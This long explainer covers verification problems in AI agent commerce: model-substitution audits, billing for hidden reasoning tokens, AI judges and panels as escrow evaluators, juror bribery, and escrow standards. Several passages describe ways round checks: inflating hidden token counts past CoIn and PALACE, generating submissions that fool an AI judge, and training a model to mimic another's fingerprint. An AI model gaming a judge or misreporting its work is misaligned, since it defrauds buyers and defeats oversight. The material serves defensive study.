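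Passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee good answers. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by all three resellers matched the right model, but they scored about 37 per cent on a medical exam, compared with 84 per cent for the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A buyer agent would have found the problem more directly by asking questions with known answers than by testing the model's identity.

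### Detecting occasional substitution

A seller that substitutes on one call in ten is harder to catch. Mei and colleagues developed an audit for this case that uses only the text of the answers. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer is to that model:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest services use different settings, which shift the scores of all their answers together. The audit first corrects for this shift, then counts answers with *z* above 3. It flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold set from many legitimate configurations.

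With 200 requests, the audit flagged no more than 6.9 per cent of test runs on any of 26 ordinary honest services. When one answer in ten came from another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The hardest substitute to detect was one version of the advertised model's previous release. When that version supplied a quarter of the answers, the audit detected it 78 per cent of the time from short answers but only 7 per cent of the time from long ones. The researchers built these mixtures for the tests, so the study doesn't measure how often real sellers substitute models.

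Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The 200 requests would cost $2 from a seller that charges a cent per answer. That is too much for a handful of purchases but reasonable for an agent that buys thousands of answers, or for a registry that shares the result. The audit needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

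Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid that requirement by asking services for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. The auditor needs sample answers from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes. It can then estimate the substituted share as

(*o* − *h*) / (*s* − *h*),

where *o* is the share of unusual answers the auditor observes, *h* is the share an honest service gives and *s* is the share the substitute gives. If these are 23, 5 and 65 per cent, the seller is substituting on about 30 per cent of calls. At that rate of substitution, the audit detected it 85 per cent of the time on average, with 1.7 per cent false alarms, for pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart.

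The method also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, because their numerical precision and software differed, so a difference between two services does not prove fraud. A seller might also recognise requests for random numbers and send those to the right model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

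TEE attestation can give stronger evidence if the seller agrees to use it. Sun and colleagues describe attested evaluations, which link a model's test results to the model that answers customers. A buyer would then know which model ran and how well it performed on the test.

### Paying for hidden thinking

Many AI models write out "thinking" before they answer, and this text can be more than ten times as long as the answer. Sellers usually hide it or show only a summary. A seller can leave the hidden text out of its price or charge for it, and each choice gives a different party a way to cheat.

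A buyer can exploit a seller whose price depends only on the visible answer. Ling and colleagues proved in May 2026 that no price based on output alone can both be fair to honest buyers and limit the effect of inflated hidden thinking. The same visible answer can cost the seller anything from *C*min to *C*max to produce, depending on how long the model thinks. If hidden and visible tokens cost the same, *C*max is at least (1 + Θ) times *C*min, where Θ is the largest possible ratio of hidden to visible tokens.

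The seller has to choose one price, *P*, for that answer. An honest buyer whose question needs little thinking pays *P*/*C*min times the cost. A buyer that provokes as much thinking as possible receives *C*max/*P* times what it pays for. Multiplying the two gives

(*P*/*C*min) × (*C*max/*P*) = *C*max/*C*min ≥ 1 + Θ.

The price cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied, so lowering one raises the other, and the larger is always at least √(1 + Θ). For example, if Θ is 15 and an answer costs between 0.25 and 4 cents to produce, the two ratios are equal at a price of one cent. The honest buyer then pays four times what its answer costs to produce, and the exploiting buyer gets an answer that costs four times the price to produce.

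Ling and colleagues found up to 2,835 resources in Coinbase's registry that sold variable amounts of computing, nearly all at a fixed price. The median price was one cent. They project that buyers could raise a seller's costs by a factor of 35 to 3,213, depending on the model, but these projections rely largely on thinking ratios from earlier research. A seller can limit the loss by capping how long the model thinks, which lowers Θ but may also make answers worse.

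### Auditing the hidden count

Charging for hidden tokens avoids this theorem, but it lets the seller exploit the buyer by overstating the count. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose an audit that keeps the thinking secret:

1. The seller divides the hidden text into blocks and converts the blocks and their tokens into embeddings, as registry searches do with listings.
2. It combines these into a hash tree, a structure whose single top-level fingerprint changes if any entry changes, and gives that fingerprint to an outside auditor.
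3. The auditor asks for a random sample of entries and checks that they belong to the tree.
4. Small AI models judge whether the sampled tokens fit their blocks and whether the blocks relate to the answer.

CoIn caught up to 94.7 per cent of cases on average when the seller had added three fake tokens for every real one. When fake tokens made up only a tenth of the tokens, it caught 40.1 per cent. It can also wrongly flag honest sellers, because some genuine reasoning has little to do with the final answer.

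A seller that knows how the audit works can overstate the count far more without being caught. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) overstated the hidden token count by an average of 1,469 per cent without CoIn detecting it, enough to turn a $100 bill into about $1,569. The hash tree shows that the seller committed to some text, but not that the model produced it while answering the question.

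Hoque and colleagues also defeated PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), which estimates the length of a model's hidden reasoning from the question and answer. As in the other case, the audit relied on evidence from the seller being audited. A seller that supplied PALACE's training data could raise the estimates by 247 per cent on average.

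Even when the buyer can see all the text, a seller can overstate the number of tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test that compares the reported count with the number the model would be expected to use, and adds up the evidence over many answers. The test caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers while keeping the risk of a false accusation below 5 per cent, but it requires access to the model's probabilities for each token. Hoque and colleagues still overstated the total by 51 per cent over 1,000 answers by mixing large overstatements with small understatements.

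Hoque and colleagues conclude that the token count has to come from something the seller doesn't control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that only counts tokens would be enough when the buyer can see the text. For hidden thinking, the TEE would also have to run the model, or the seller could give it invented text to count. They discuss these remedies but did not build them.

Until sellers offer such meters, a buyer agent can avoid relying on the seller's usage count by paying a fixed price per answer. The seller then gains nothing by overstating usage, but it can save money by reducing how much reasoning the model does. The seller would still be using the model it named, so the agent would have to detect the reduction from the quality of the answers.

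## Who can judge work that no program can check?

The two-page summary in the 10 USDC data-cleaning job needs a reader to judge it, as do reports, designs and advice. Two good summaries may share almost no sentences, and a poor one can have the right length, headings and figures, so no fixed test can separate good summaries from poor ones. The escrow therefore has to rely on an evaluator's judgement.

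An evaluator can fail in four ways. It can mistakenly approve poor work or reject good work. It can stay silent until the deadline, when the money usually goes back to the buyer and an honest seller goes unpaid. It can take a bribe. The work itself can also sway it, because the seller writes the text the evaluator reads. A second opinion may catch a mistake but does little against silence, and a penalty for false verdicts may deter bribery without improving the evaluator's judgment.

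Cost pushes small jobs towards AI evaluators. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how betting markets settle, puts the cost of 20 minutes of checking by a person at $4 and that of an AI model's search for evidence at no more than about 20 cents. For the 10 USDC job, the person's checking would cost 40 per cent of the price and the AI model's search at most about 2 per cent.

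### How often AI judges approve poor work

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues had 14 AI models judge the same 120 answers to users' requests. The answers came from HelpSteer2, a public collection in which people had scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers took 24 answers at each score and counted a 3 or 4 as good, which gave 48 good answers and 72 below standard. The models saw the scoring guide but not the human scores. A model approved an answer by giving it at least a 3.

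The table shows results for four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The numbers in the first three names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Below-standard answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The models that approved fewer poor answers also approved fewer good ones. Some of the difference is skill, since the 9B model made far fewer errors in total than the 2B model. But Qwen3.6 Plus seems merely stricter than the 9B model, since it approved three fewer poor answers and six fewer good ones.

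Of the 48 answers that the 9B model approved, 19 were below standard. The share would be lower in a market where most sellers do good work, because 60 per cent of this sample was poor by design. The human scores are also opinions, and the difference between a 2 and a 3 is slight. If the buyer and seller agreed on an acceptance condition in advance, a judge might have more information on which to base a decision.

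Missing verdicts were a separate problem. GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its 1,024-token limit before finishing. Sun and colleagues passed all the verdicts to an ERC-8183 escrow, which carried out each one and refunded the buyer when none arrived. They then reread the same outputs with a more forgiving program, which accepted scores surrounded by extra text but never changed them. Across all the judges and panels they tested, this turned 91 missing verdicts into 67 payments and 24 rejections. The sellers in those 67 cases had gone unpaid because of how the judge formatted its score. Of the 67 answers, 27 were good and 40 were poor.

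AI judges also disagree with one another. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Chou in which agreement among judges of code quality was only 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is full agreement. The attitude set by the prompt had a large effect in that study. The paper also cites Mohammadi's finding that judges noticed only 45 per cent of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct.

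### Adding a third judge

Sun and colleagues paired Qwen3.5 9B with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, and required both to approve an answer. Wrong approvals fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma rejected none of the 19 wrong answers. It approved 17 and returned no usable verdict on the other two, which accounts for the drop.

The researchers then added Ministral 3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Its effect depended on the voting rule.

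| Who must approve | Below-standard answers approved (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B alone | 19 |
| Both Qwen and Gemma | 17 |
| All three | 13 |
| Any two of the three | 34 |

When all three judges must approve an answer, a new judge can only remove approvals. Adding Ministral reduced the number of poor answers approved from 17 to 13, but it also held back more good answers and left more cases without a decision.

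Under majority voting, the original 17 poor answers still pass because they already have two votes. Ministral's vote can also turn a single approval into a majority, which let through another 17 poor answers. Qwen, the strictest judge, could no longer block an answer by itself. Gemma and Ministral outvoted it on at least 15 of the additional 17, since Qwen had approved only two poor answers outside the original group.

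Larger panels were more predictable but typically no more accurate. Sun and colleagues tried every panel of one, three, five or seven of the eight models that they ran on their own machines. Under majority voting, the median panel of each size approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers. Single models approved between 19 and 67, and panels of seven between 42 and 50. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the poor answers on their own, and a panel made up mostly of lenient models will be lenient even if each judges independently.

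### Why seven judges can count for fewer than two

The usual argument for a panel is that its judges make different mistakes, which a majority vote cancels out. AI judges often learn from similar data and may run on the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues work out how much these shared mistakes weaken a panel.

Suppose each of *n* judges is wrong with probability *e*, which is below one half, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. Count a wrong vote as 1 and a right vote as 0. One vote then has variance *e*(1 − *e*), and each pair of votes has covariance *ρe*(1 − *e*). Adding these up for all the judges and pairs gives the variance of the share of wrong votes:

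*σ*² = [*n* × *e*(1 − *e*) + *n*(*n* − 1) × *ρe*(1 − *e*)] / *n*² = *e*(1 − *e*) / *n*eff,

where

*n*eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

This *n*eff is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much as the panel's. It equals *n* if *ρ* is zero. If *ρ* is positive, it cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges the buyer pays.

The majority is wrong when at least half the votes are wrong, counting ties as errors. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far above its average, then gives

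P(majority wrong) ≤ *σ*² / (*σ*² + (½ − *e*)²).

If seven judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, then *n*eff is 7/4, or 1.75, and *σ*² is 0.16/1.75, or about 0.091. The bound is 0.091/(0.091 + 0.09), or about 0.50. With independent judges, *σ*² would be about 0.023 and the bound about 0.20.

Actual error rates can be much lower than these upper bounds. Seven independent judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would produce a wrong majority only about 3 per cent of the time. But the upper bound for the correlated panel is 0.50, so a buyer has no assurance that the panel is more accurate than a single judge.

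Adding judges to a panel does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each judge is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and that all the judges share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise. The majority of a seven-judge panel would be wrong in about 12 per cent of cases, and the majority of a thousand-judge panel would still be wrong in 10 per cent. In general, if judges share one judgement a fraction *ρ* of the time and each has an error rate of *e*, the panel is wrong at least *ρe* of the time, whatever its size.

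Measured correlations are not far below the 0.5 in this example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time.

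The panel also did little or no better than its best single judge. It scored 72.0 per cent against that judge's 71.8 in the main test, and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower in two others. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, and people also disagree about many of the items.

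Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-labelled product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.9 independent judges at the first correlation and 2.9 at the second. The study's 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

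### Writing for the judge

A seller can also raise its chance of approval by making the summary read well, and with some AI judges this helps more than careful analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked papers that AI models had written for the Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal. It scored every paper higher than the human examiners did and barely distinguished much better papers from much worse ones. It roughly agreed with the examiners about style and language but missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found.

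A more determined seller can generate many versions of the work and submit the one that a copy of the judge scores highest. Gozel (2026, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*) tested this kind of search on code, with a judge configured exactly as its documentation describes. The search had no access to the correct answers, and it needs no hidden instruction.

The effect disappeared when the judge solved the task itself and committed to its answer before seeing the submission, then accepted the submission only if the two matched. In each of two runs, none of 96 attempts succeeded. Developers don't seem to use this defence. Gozel examined 24 default configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found it in none of them. Nine had a variant that earlier research had found ineffective, and Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typing error.

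As the paper's title suggests, a judge that gets the task wrong will reject a correct answer and accept one with the same mistake. The method also suits tasks where correct answers match, but two good summaries of 40,000 supplier records will differ. Before reading a summary, an evaluator could instead list the main facts it should contain, such as the number of suppliers and the largest categories. That would protect the factual part of the verdict, but good prose could still sway the rest.

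### What it costs to buy a verdict

An evaluator with no deposit at stake risks only its future income from judging. Anyone who offers more than that income can buy a false approval. For a newly created identity, it may be close to zero, however much money the escrow holds. ERC-8183 lets the buyer choose the evaluator and requires no deposit from it. A buyer that secretly controls the evaluator can reject good work without bribing anyone.

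A bond raises the price. Suppose release of the money takes *t* approvals, each evaluator has deposited a bond *b* for this job alone, and an evaluator who approves bad work loses the bond with probability *q*. A false vote then costs *qb* on average. A bribed evaluator will want at least that much in compensation, and a seller that controls the evaluator bears the loss itself. The seller needs at least *t* false votes to collect its gain *g*, so an attack that succeeds with probability *P* earns at most

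(*g* − *tqb*) × *P*.

This is negative when

*b* > *g* / (*tq*).

If the gain is $100, releasing the money takes two approvals, and the chance of detection is 0.25, each evaluator's deposit *b* must exceed 100/(2 × 0.25), or $200, so the two evaluators together must lock up more than $400 to protect $100. For the 10 USDC job, each would have to deposit more than 20 USDC, and would want payment for tying up the money and for the risk of losing it by mistake.

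The calculation holds only under several conditions. An evaluator that pledges one bond for ten jobs at once may have far too little at stake in each. The forfeited money must not go to another identity that the attacker controls. And if the scheme punishes false approvals but not false rejections, an evaluator can avoid penalties by rejecting everything.

Bonds also don't protect against mistakes that the judges share. Sun and colleagues show that an attacker can either buy the judges' votes or find a text that misleads them, whichever is cheaper. If a misleading summary costs $5 to produce, raising the bonds from $200 to $2,000 leaves the cheapest attack at $5.

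### What a recorded approval can show

The bond formula depends on *q*, the chance that a false approval leads to a penalty. To impose a penalty, someone has to show afterwards that the approval was false, and the blockchain record may not contain the evidence.

Sun and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In both, a seller submits a reference to its work, such as a web address, and the evaluator approves. The reference leads to a good summary in one history and a worthless page in the other. ERC-8183 doesn't require the reference to determine the contents, so both histories can leave the same record, with the same reference, evaluator, approval and payment. Someone who has only that record can't tell whether the approval was wrongful.

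The result affects reputations too. An evaluator with a thousand recorded approvals may have judged a thousand jobs well or opened none of them.

Adding a cryptographic fingerprint of the delivered work to the record prevents the seller from replacing the work later. If the record also contains a proof that the work meets a stated condition, the two histories no longer look alike. That is enough for the sorted file. For the summary, a fingerprint shows which text the evaluator judged, but not whether the text was good. Another judge could review the decision using the evaluator's reasons and the scoring guide, but the two might honestly disagree.

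For that reason, *q* may be zero for subjective work. An evaluator who took a bribe can say the summary seemed good enough, and nobody can prove otherwise. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ambiguous bets, where a penalty for departing from the "correct" answer has no clear meaning if no single answer is correct. As *q* falls towards zero, the bond the formula requires grows without limit, and at zero no bond is enough.

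### Kleros and its juries

Some systems avoid having to prove the truth by penalising judges who disagree with the majority. They assume that jurors who can't coordinate will expect one another to vote honestly, and will do the same in order to be on the winning side. Kleros, the online court mentioned earlier for its stake-weighted selection, works this way. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, describes the steps:

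1. Jurors deposit Kleros's token, PNK, in a specialised court.
2. When someone files a dispute, the system draws jurors at random, with chances proportional to their deposits.
3. The jurors vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.
4. Those who voted for it share the fees and take the stakes that the others lose.
5. Each appeal doubles the panel and adds one juror, so a panel of three grows to seven, then 15, then 31.

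A lone bribed juror risks a penalty even on a subjective question, because the others will probably outvote it. Appeals make bribery more expensive, since an attacker who needed two votes out of three then needs 16 out of 31. But if the attacker wins the final round, the honest jurors are penalized instead.

The method also rewards jurors for copying one another. After a large rise in disputes in 2025, Kleros reported in its May 2026 update that visible votes may lead jurors to follow earlier ones. It has proposed a version of one court that hides votes until everyone has voted. Hiding votes should lower *ρ* in the committee formula.

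Kleros is expensive for small jobs. One proposal for a new Kleros court, listed on Goverland, a site that tracks votes on such proposals, sets the fee at 0.02 ether per juror and puts half of the 7,400 PNK minimum stake at risk. If ether trades at $2,000, three jurors would cost $120, twelve times the price of the data-cleaning job.

In the best-known complaint against Kleros, *The Kleros experiment has failed*, the pseudonymous writer deepfivalue alleges that linked accounts with money in the insurance pool held more than half the votes in several rounds and used them to reject valid insurance claims. The writer took part in one of the cases and admits to being biased, so this is weak evidence of what happened. But the design does allow a conflicted party with a large enough deposit to dominate a small court.

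### UMA and the voters who placed the bets

The largest public record of this kind of judging comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Disputes go to UMA, a protocol whose token holders vote to settle them. The voters have to decide whether words such as "agreement" or "suit" fit what happened, much as an evaluator decides whether a summary is "clear", although the bets are not purchases of services.

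UMA relies on challenges, as do the bonded computation results described earlier. Anyone proposing an answer typically posts a $750 bond, and a challenger has to match it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the challenge period as two hours to two days. If someone objects, the question can go to a vote, which takes two to four days. Token holders get one vote per token, and those who vote for a losing answer pay a penalty.

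In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted only 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 per cent. The rarity of disputes keeps the system cheap, but it doesn't show that 99 per cent of the answers were right, because a wrong answer also stands if nobody thinks it worth $750 to object. The same records contain 1,549 clarifications of the betting rules by the markets' creators. Most came after the system had opened the question for an answer, so the rules could change after people had placed their bets. A buyer and seller who don't define "good summary" until the work arrives risk the same problem.

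Three disputes show how the voting can go wrong:

- In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in bets asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. No such agreement existed, but the vote went to "yes". According to *Accord*, one holder with about a quarter of the voting power changed the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and refused refunds, as Web3 Is Going Just Great, a site that records cryptocurrency failures, reported.
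- In mid-2025, traders argued over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. The vote went to "no". One of UMA's founders denied any manipulation, as Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* The total value of UMA's tokens was then $95 million, while the market had seen $242 million in trades, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.
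- In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran turned on the word "permanent". Nine token holders controlled half the votes, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

The mineral deal is the best evidence that a large holder can override the facts, because it was the only one of the three cases with a clear right answer. In the other two, reasonable people could read the rules differently, so the losers' anger is weak evidence of such an override.

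Conflicts of interest are common, however. A Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts (cited in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes (The Defiant, 2026). A stake in the outcome doesn't prove that someone voted dishonestly, but an ordinary court would remove a juror who had one.

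Liu and colleagues checked whether bribing voters or buying votes could be profitable. Among 3,029 challenged markets, they found 24 in which the potential gain from a false result exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. They used the total money in each market as the gain, which probably overstates what one attacker could win. But voters whose false answer wins pay no penalty, because UMA treats the winning answer as correct.

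The proposed remedy is a second level of review. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who voted falsely. This restores a positive *q* for questions with a definite answer, but it does not help with ambiguous questions, and it brings back a central authority that both sides have to trust.

AI models could take over some of the routine cases. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputes that UMA had settled and limited the models to information from before each ruling. The best model agreed with UMA 89.6 per cent of the time. A model that matched a wrong ruling would still be counted as correct, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

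Even the cheaper designs suit larger contracts better than small ones. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, rewards of up to $120 attracted enough voters in 99 per cent of cases, assuming that checking cost each voter about $1. A buyer of a 10 USDC summary can't spend that much, and will probably rely on one AI judge or a quick look by a person. The buyer can still split the job so that most of the payment depends on a program's checks and only the part for the summary depends on the evaluator's verdict.

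## How should an escrow be designed so that payment depends on delivery?

A check on delivered work protects the buyer only if its result determines whether the seller gets paid. That is hard to arrange between strangers. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed that two parties who may each cheat can't be sure of a fair exchange without a third party they both trust. Because messages travel one at a time, one side gets everything it wants first and can then stop before the other side does.

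Escrow adds a third party to the transaction. A blockchain contract can fill part of that role by holding the money and paying it out under published rules. But it has no access to files on someone's server, so a person or program has to report whether acceptable work arrived, and both sides have to trust that report.

### The 10 USDC job under ERC-8183

In the draft standard by Crapis and colleagues, the data-cleaning job would run like this:

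1. The buyer creates a job that names the evaluator, the deadline, the work and usually the seller. The job is "Open", and no money has moved.
2. The two sides settle on a price, and the buyer deposits 10 USDC. The job is "Funded".
3. The seller does the work and submits a 32-byte reference to it, such as a fingerprint of the file. The job is "Submitted".
4. The evaluator either completes the job, which pays the seller minus any fees, or rejects it, which refunds the buyer.
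5. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer, and the job is "Expired".

The buyer can cancel only while the job is Open. After that, it can't withdraw its money until the deadline, which protects a seller that has started work. A rejection or refund is final, because the standard has no appeal process.

The Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), from the agent platform Virtuals Protocol, works similarly. (Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* notes that OpenAI and Stripe use the same initials for an unrelated checkout protocol.) Delphi Digital's *Virtuals Agent Commerce Protocol* describes four phases. The parties identify each other in the request phase. In the second phase, they negotiate the price, deadline and success criteria, and record the agreement on the blockchain. The money goes into escrow in the transaction phase, and the evaluation phase determines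 who gets it.

Xiong and colleagues traced these jobs on Base. The buyer pays through x402 into an escrow contract that all ACP jobs on Base share, and a separate step marks the job as funded. The contract later pays the seller or refunds the buyer. The x402 payment doesn't include a job number, so an outsider can't tell which job it paid for. A buyer that reviews the seller will therefore find it hard to prove that it bought the work it describes.

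### Who can cheat at each step

| State of the job | How someone can cheat | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The seller raises the price just before the buyer deposits | A deposit that fails unless the price is the expected one |
| Funded | The seller does nothing and ties up the buyer's money, or the evaluator rejects the job after the seller has started | A short deadline; an evaluator the buyer doesn't control |
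| Submitted | The evaluator approves bad work, rejects good work or stays silent | A program as evaluator, where the work allows it |
| Past the deadline, with money still in escrow | The buyer claims a refund for good work before a slow evaluator approves it | A deadline that leaves time for checking |

ERC-8183 lets a buyer name itself as evaluator, so a dishonest buyer can easily get free work. The seller delivers the cleaned file, and the buyer copies it, rejects the job and gets its 10 USDC back. The buyer also gets the refund if it stays silent until the deadline. It can do the same by naming as evaluator a second address that it secretly owns, which is harder to spot. The seller can refuse jobs with an evaluator it doesn't know, or encrypt the file so that only the evaluator can read it before payment, but ERC-8183 requires neither.

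In the online discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, one participant proposes drawing evaluators by lottery from people who have deposited a stake, so that buyers can't pick their own judge. Another asks why the buyer can't release the money directly. Letting the buyer approve work but not reject it would speed up honest deals without making refusal easier. Another point raised in the discussion is that evaluators have no "abstain" option, so one that can't assess a job has to approve it, reject it or let it expire.

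The buyer can also attach a hook, an extra program that the escrow contract runs before and after most steps. If the hook fails whenever the evaluator tries to approve the work, the seller never gets paid, and the buyer collects a refund after the deadline because hooks can't block refunds. The sample code published with the standard makes this trick harder by accepting only hooks that the contract's administrator has approved.

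That sample code also has weaknesses. The standard requires a deposit to state the expected price, but the code leaves out this check, so a seller could raise the price at the last moment. A wallet that lets the contract take no more than 10 USDC would block the overcharge. The code also pays the evaluator a fee only for approvals. With a 5 per cent fee, the evaluator of this job would earn 50 cents by approving it and nothing by rejecting it. The administrator can replace the contract's code or raise the fees at any time, even to the whole payment, so both sides have to trust the administrator too. These gaps support a warning from OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, that many agent payment standards are drafts that few independent auditors have reviewed.

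An escrow can protect the fee but leave the buyer's capital exposed, as one of the draft's examples shows. A buyer hires a seller to convert one token into another. The contract holds the seller's fee, while a hook forwards the buyer's capital to the seller. The seller can't submit the job without depositing the converted tokens, but if the seller never submits, the buyer gets back only the fee. As the example describes it, a seller entrusted with $1,000 for a $1 fee could keep the $1,000.

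### Testing three kinds of evaluator

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues ran the unmodified ERC-8183 escrow on a private blockchain with three kinds of evaluator. The task was to compute a document's digest, which has only one right answer. They used four documents and caused each failure deliberately, so the counts show which failures the designs allow, not how often they happen.

The first evaluator was an address whose owner simply signed a verdict. The second was a program that recomputed the digest, but only its operator could start it. The third was the same program, but the seller could start it too.

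| Evaluator | Nonconforming work paid | Conforming work paid | Paid after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner signs a verdict | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Program, started by its operator | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Program, started by operator or seller | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The program stopped every wrong payment but didn't protect honest sellers while the operator controlled it. The operator can't reject good work but can decline to run the check, in which case the buyer gets a refund at the deadline. Letting the seller start the program fixed this, though the seller still has to do so before the deadline and before the buyer claims a refund.

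A second experiment used eight AI models as sellers. Each did eight digest tasks with software tools, and all 64 results were correct. A strict reader would still have left nine answers unpaid because the model wrapped the digest in the wrong format, including all eight from one small Qwen model. Sun and colleagues then made the reader more tolerant. When they replaced the correct digests with wrong ones, the evaluator that only signs still paid for all 64 answers, while the program that sellers could start rejected them all. That program also paid for all 64 correct answers when the operator was silent.

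Checking a document on the blockchain costs more than signing an approval. Blockchains measure computing work in "gas", which users pay for. A signed approval used 81,523 gas, while a check used between 247,870 and 1,702,640, depending on the document's length. Each extra byte added about 40 gas. If the 40,000 supplier records take up 4 megabytes, checking them this way would need roughly 160 million gas, or about 2,000 times as much as a signature. For a file of that size, it makes more sense to run the check elsewhere and give the contract a short proof or attestation of the result.

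### Guarantee closure

Sun and colleagues generalize from such failures to a rule they call guarantee closure. A task needs certain guarantees, for example that the seller delivered a correctly sorted file. Each guarantee must exist under stated assumptions, and every later decision that relies on it must use it. An escrow that pays without checking the proof of sorting fails the second requirement, even if the proof is valid.

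A "hole" is a missing guarantee, and a "break" is a guarantee that exists but is ignored. If only one evaluator can approve the supplier file and it stops responding, the escrow has a hole because the seller has no way to get its work accepted. If the seller has a valid proof but the contract releases money on a signature alone, the escrow has a break. Fixing a hole requires a new source of evidence or another way to get approval, while fixing a break requires only a change to the payment step.

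Before paying, the escrow has to check that the receipt matches the job. Otherwise, a seller could collect 10 USDC with a genuine approval for another customer's file. The escrow also has to check who issued the receipt, what evidence and assumptions it rests on, and when it expires.

Sun and colleagues applied the rule to eight simulated workflows with 68 requirements in total. The original designs met nine requirements and had 18 holes and three breaks. There wasn't enough evidence to judge the other 38. After all the prepared repairs were applied, the designs had no breaks but still had 12 holes. They met only 16 requirements, and none of the eight workflows achieved full closure.

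One repair let the seller start the check after the evaluator had been silent or had wrongly rejected the work. It didn't help when the evaluator had approved the work with a faulty receipt, because the repair treated that approval as final. The payment step then refused the receipt, and the honest seller got nothing. A seller therefore needs to be able to start the check after any unusable verdict, and the deadline has to leave time for it. In the simulation, approval had to reach the payment contract by step 12 and could take ten steps to arrive, so the seller had to recover by step 2.

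### How A402 ties payment to the result

A402, a prototype that Li and colleagues published in March 2026, replaces the evaluator's signature with hardware and cryptography. It builds on payment channels, in which the buyer deposits money on the blockchain once, say $100, and the buyer and seller sign a new division of it after each purchase, such as $90 and $10. Only the opening deposit and the final division go on the blockchain, which makes small payments cheap. But an ordinary channel tracks only balances, not services, so either the buyer has to pay before delivery or the seller has to deliver before payment.

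A402 solves this with adaptor signatures. The seller picks a secret number *t* and publishes *T* = *t* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Computing *T* from *t* is easy, but finding *t* from *T* is infeasible. The seller then produces a "pre-signature" *ŝ*, which anyone can check against *T* but which the blockchain won't accept. The complete signature is

*s* = *ŝ* + *t*.

Anyone who sees both *ŝ* and *s* can compute the secret, because *t* = *s* − *ŝ*. The seller therefore can't use the complete signature to collect its money without revealing *t*.

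The seller's service runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A second TEE program, the vault, handles the channel for the buyer. One purchase goes as follows:

1. The vault sets aside the price and sends the request. If no valid reply arrives in time, it frees the money again.
2. The seller's TEE runs the service, picks *t* and encrypts the result with it. It sends the vault the encrypted result, *T* and a pre-signature that covers the price and a fingerprint of the result.
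3. The vault checks the pre-signature and signs a payment that the seller can collect only by revealing *t*.
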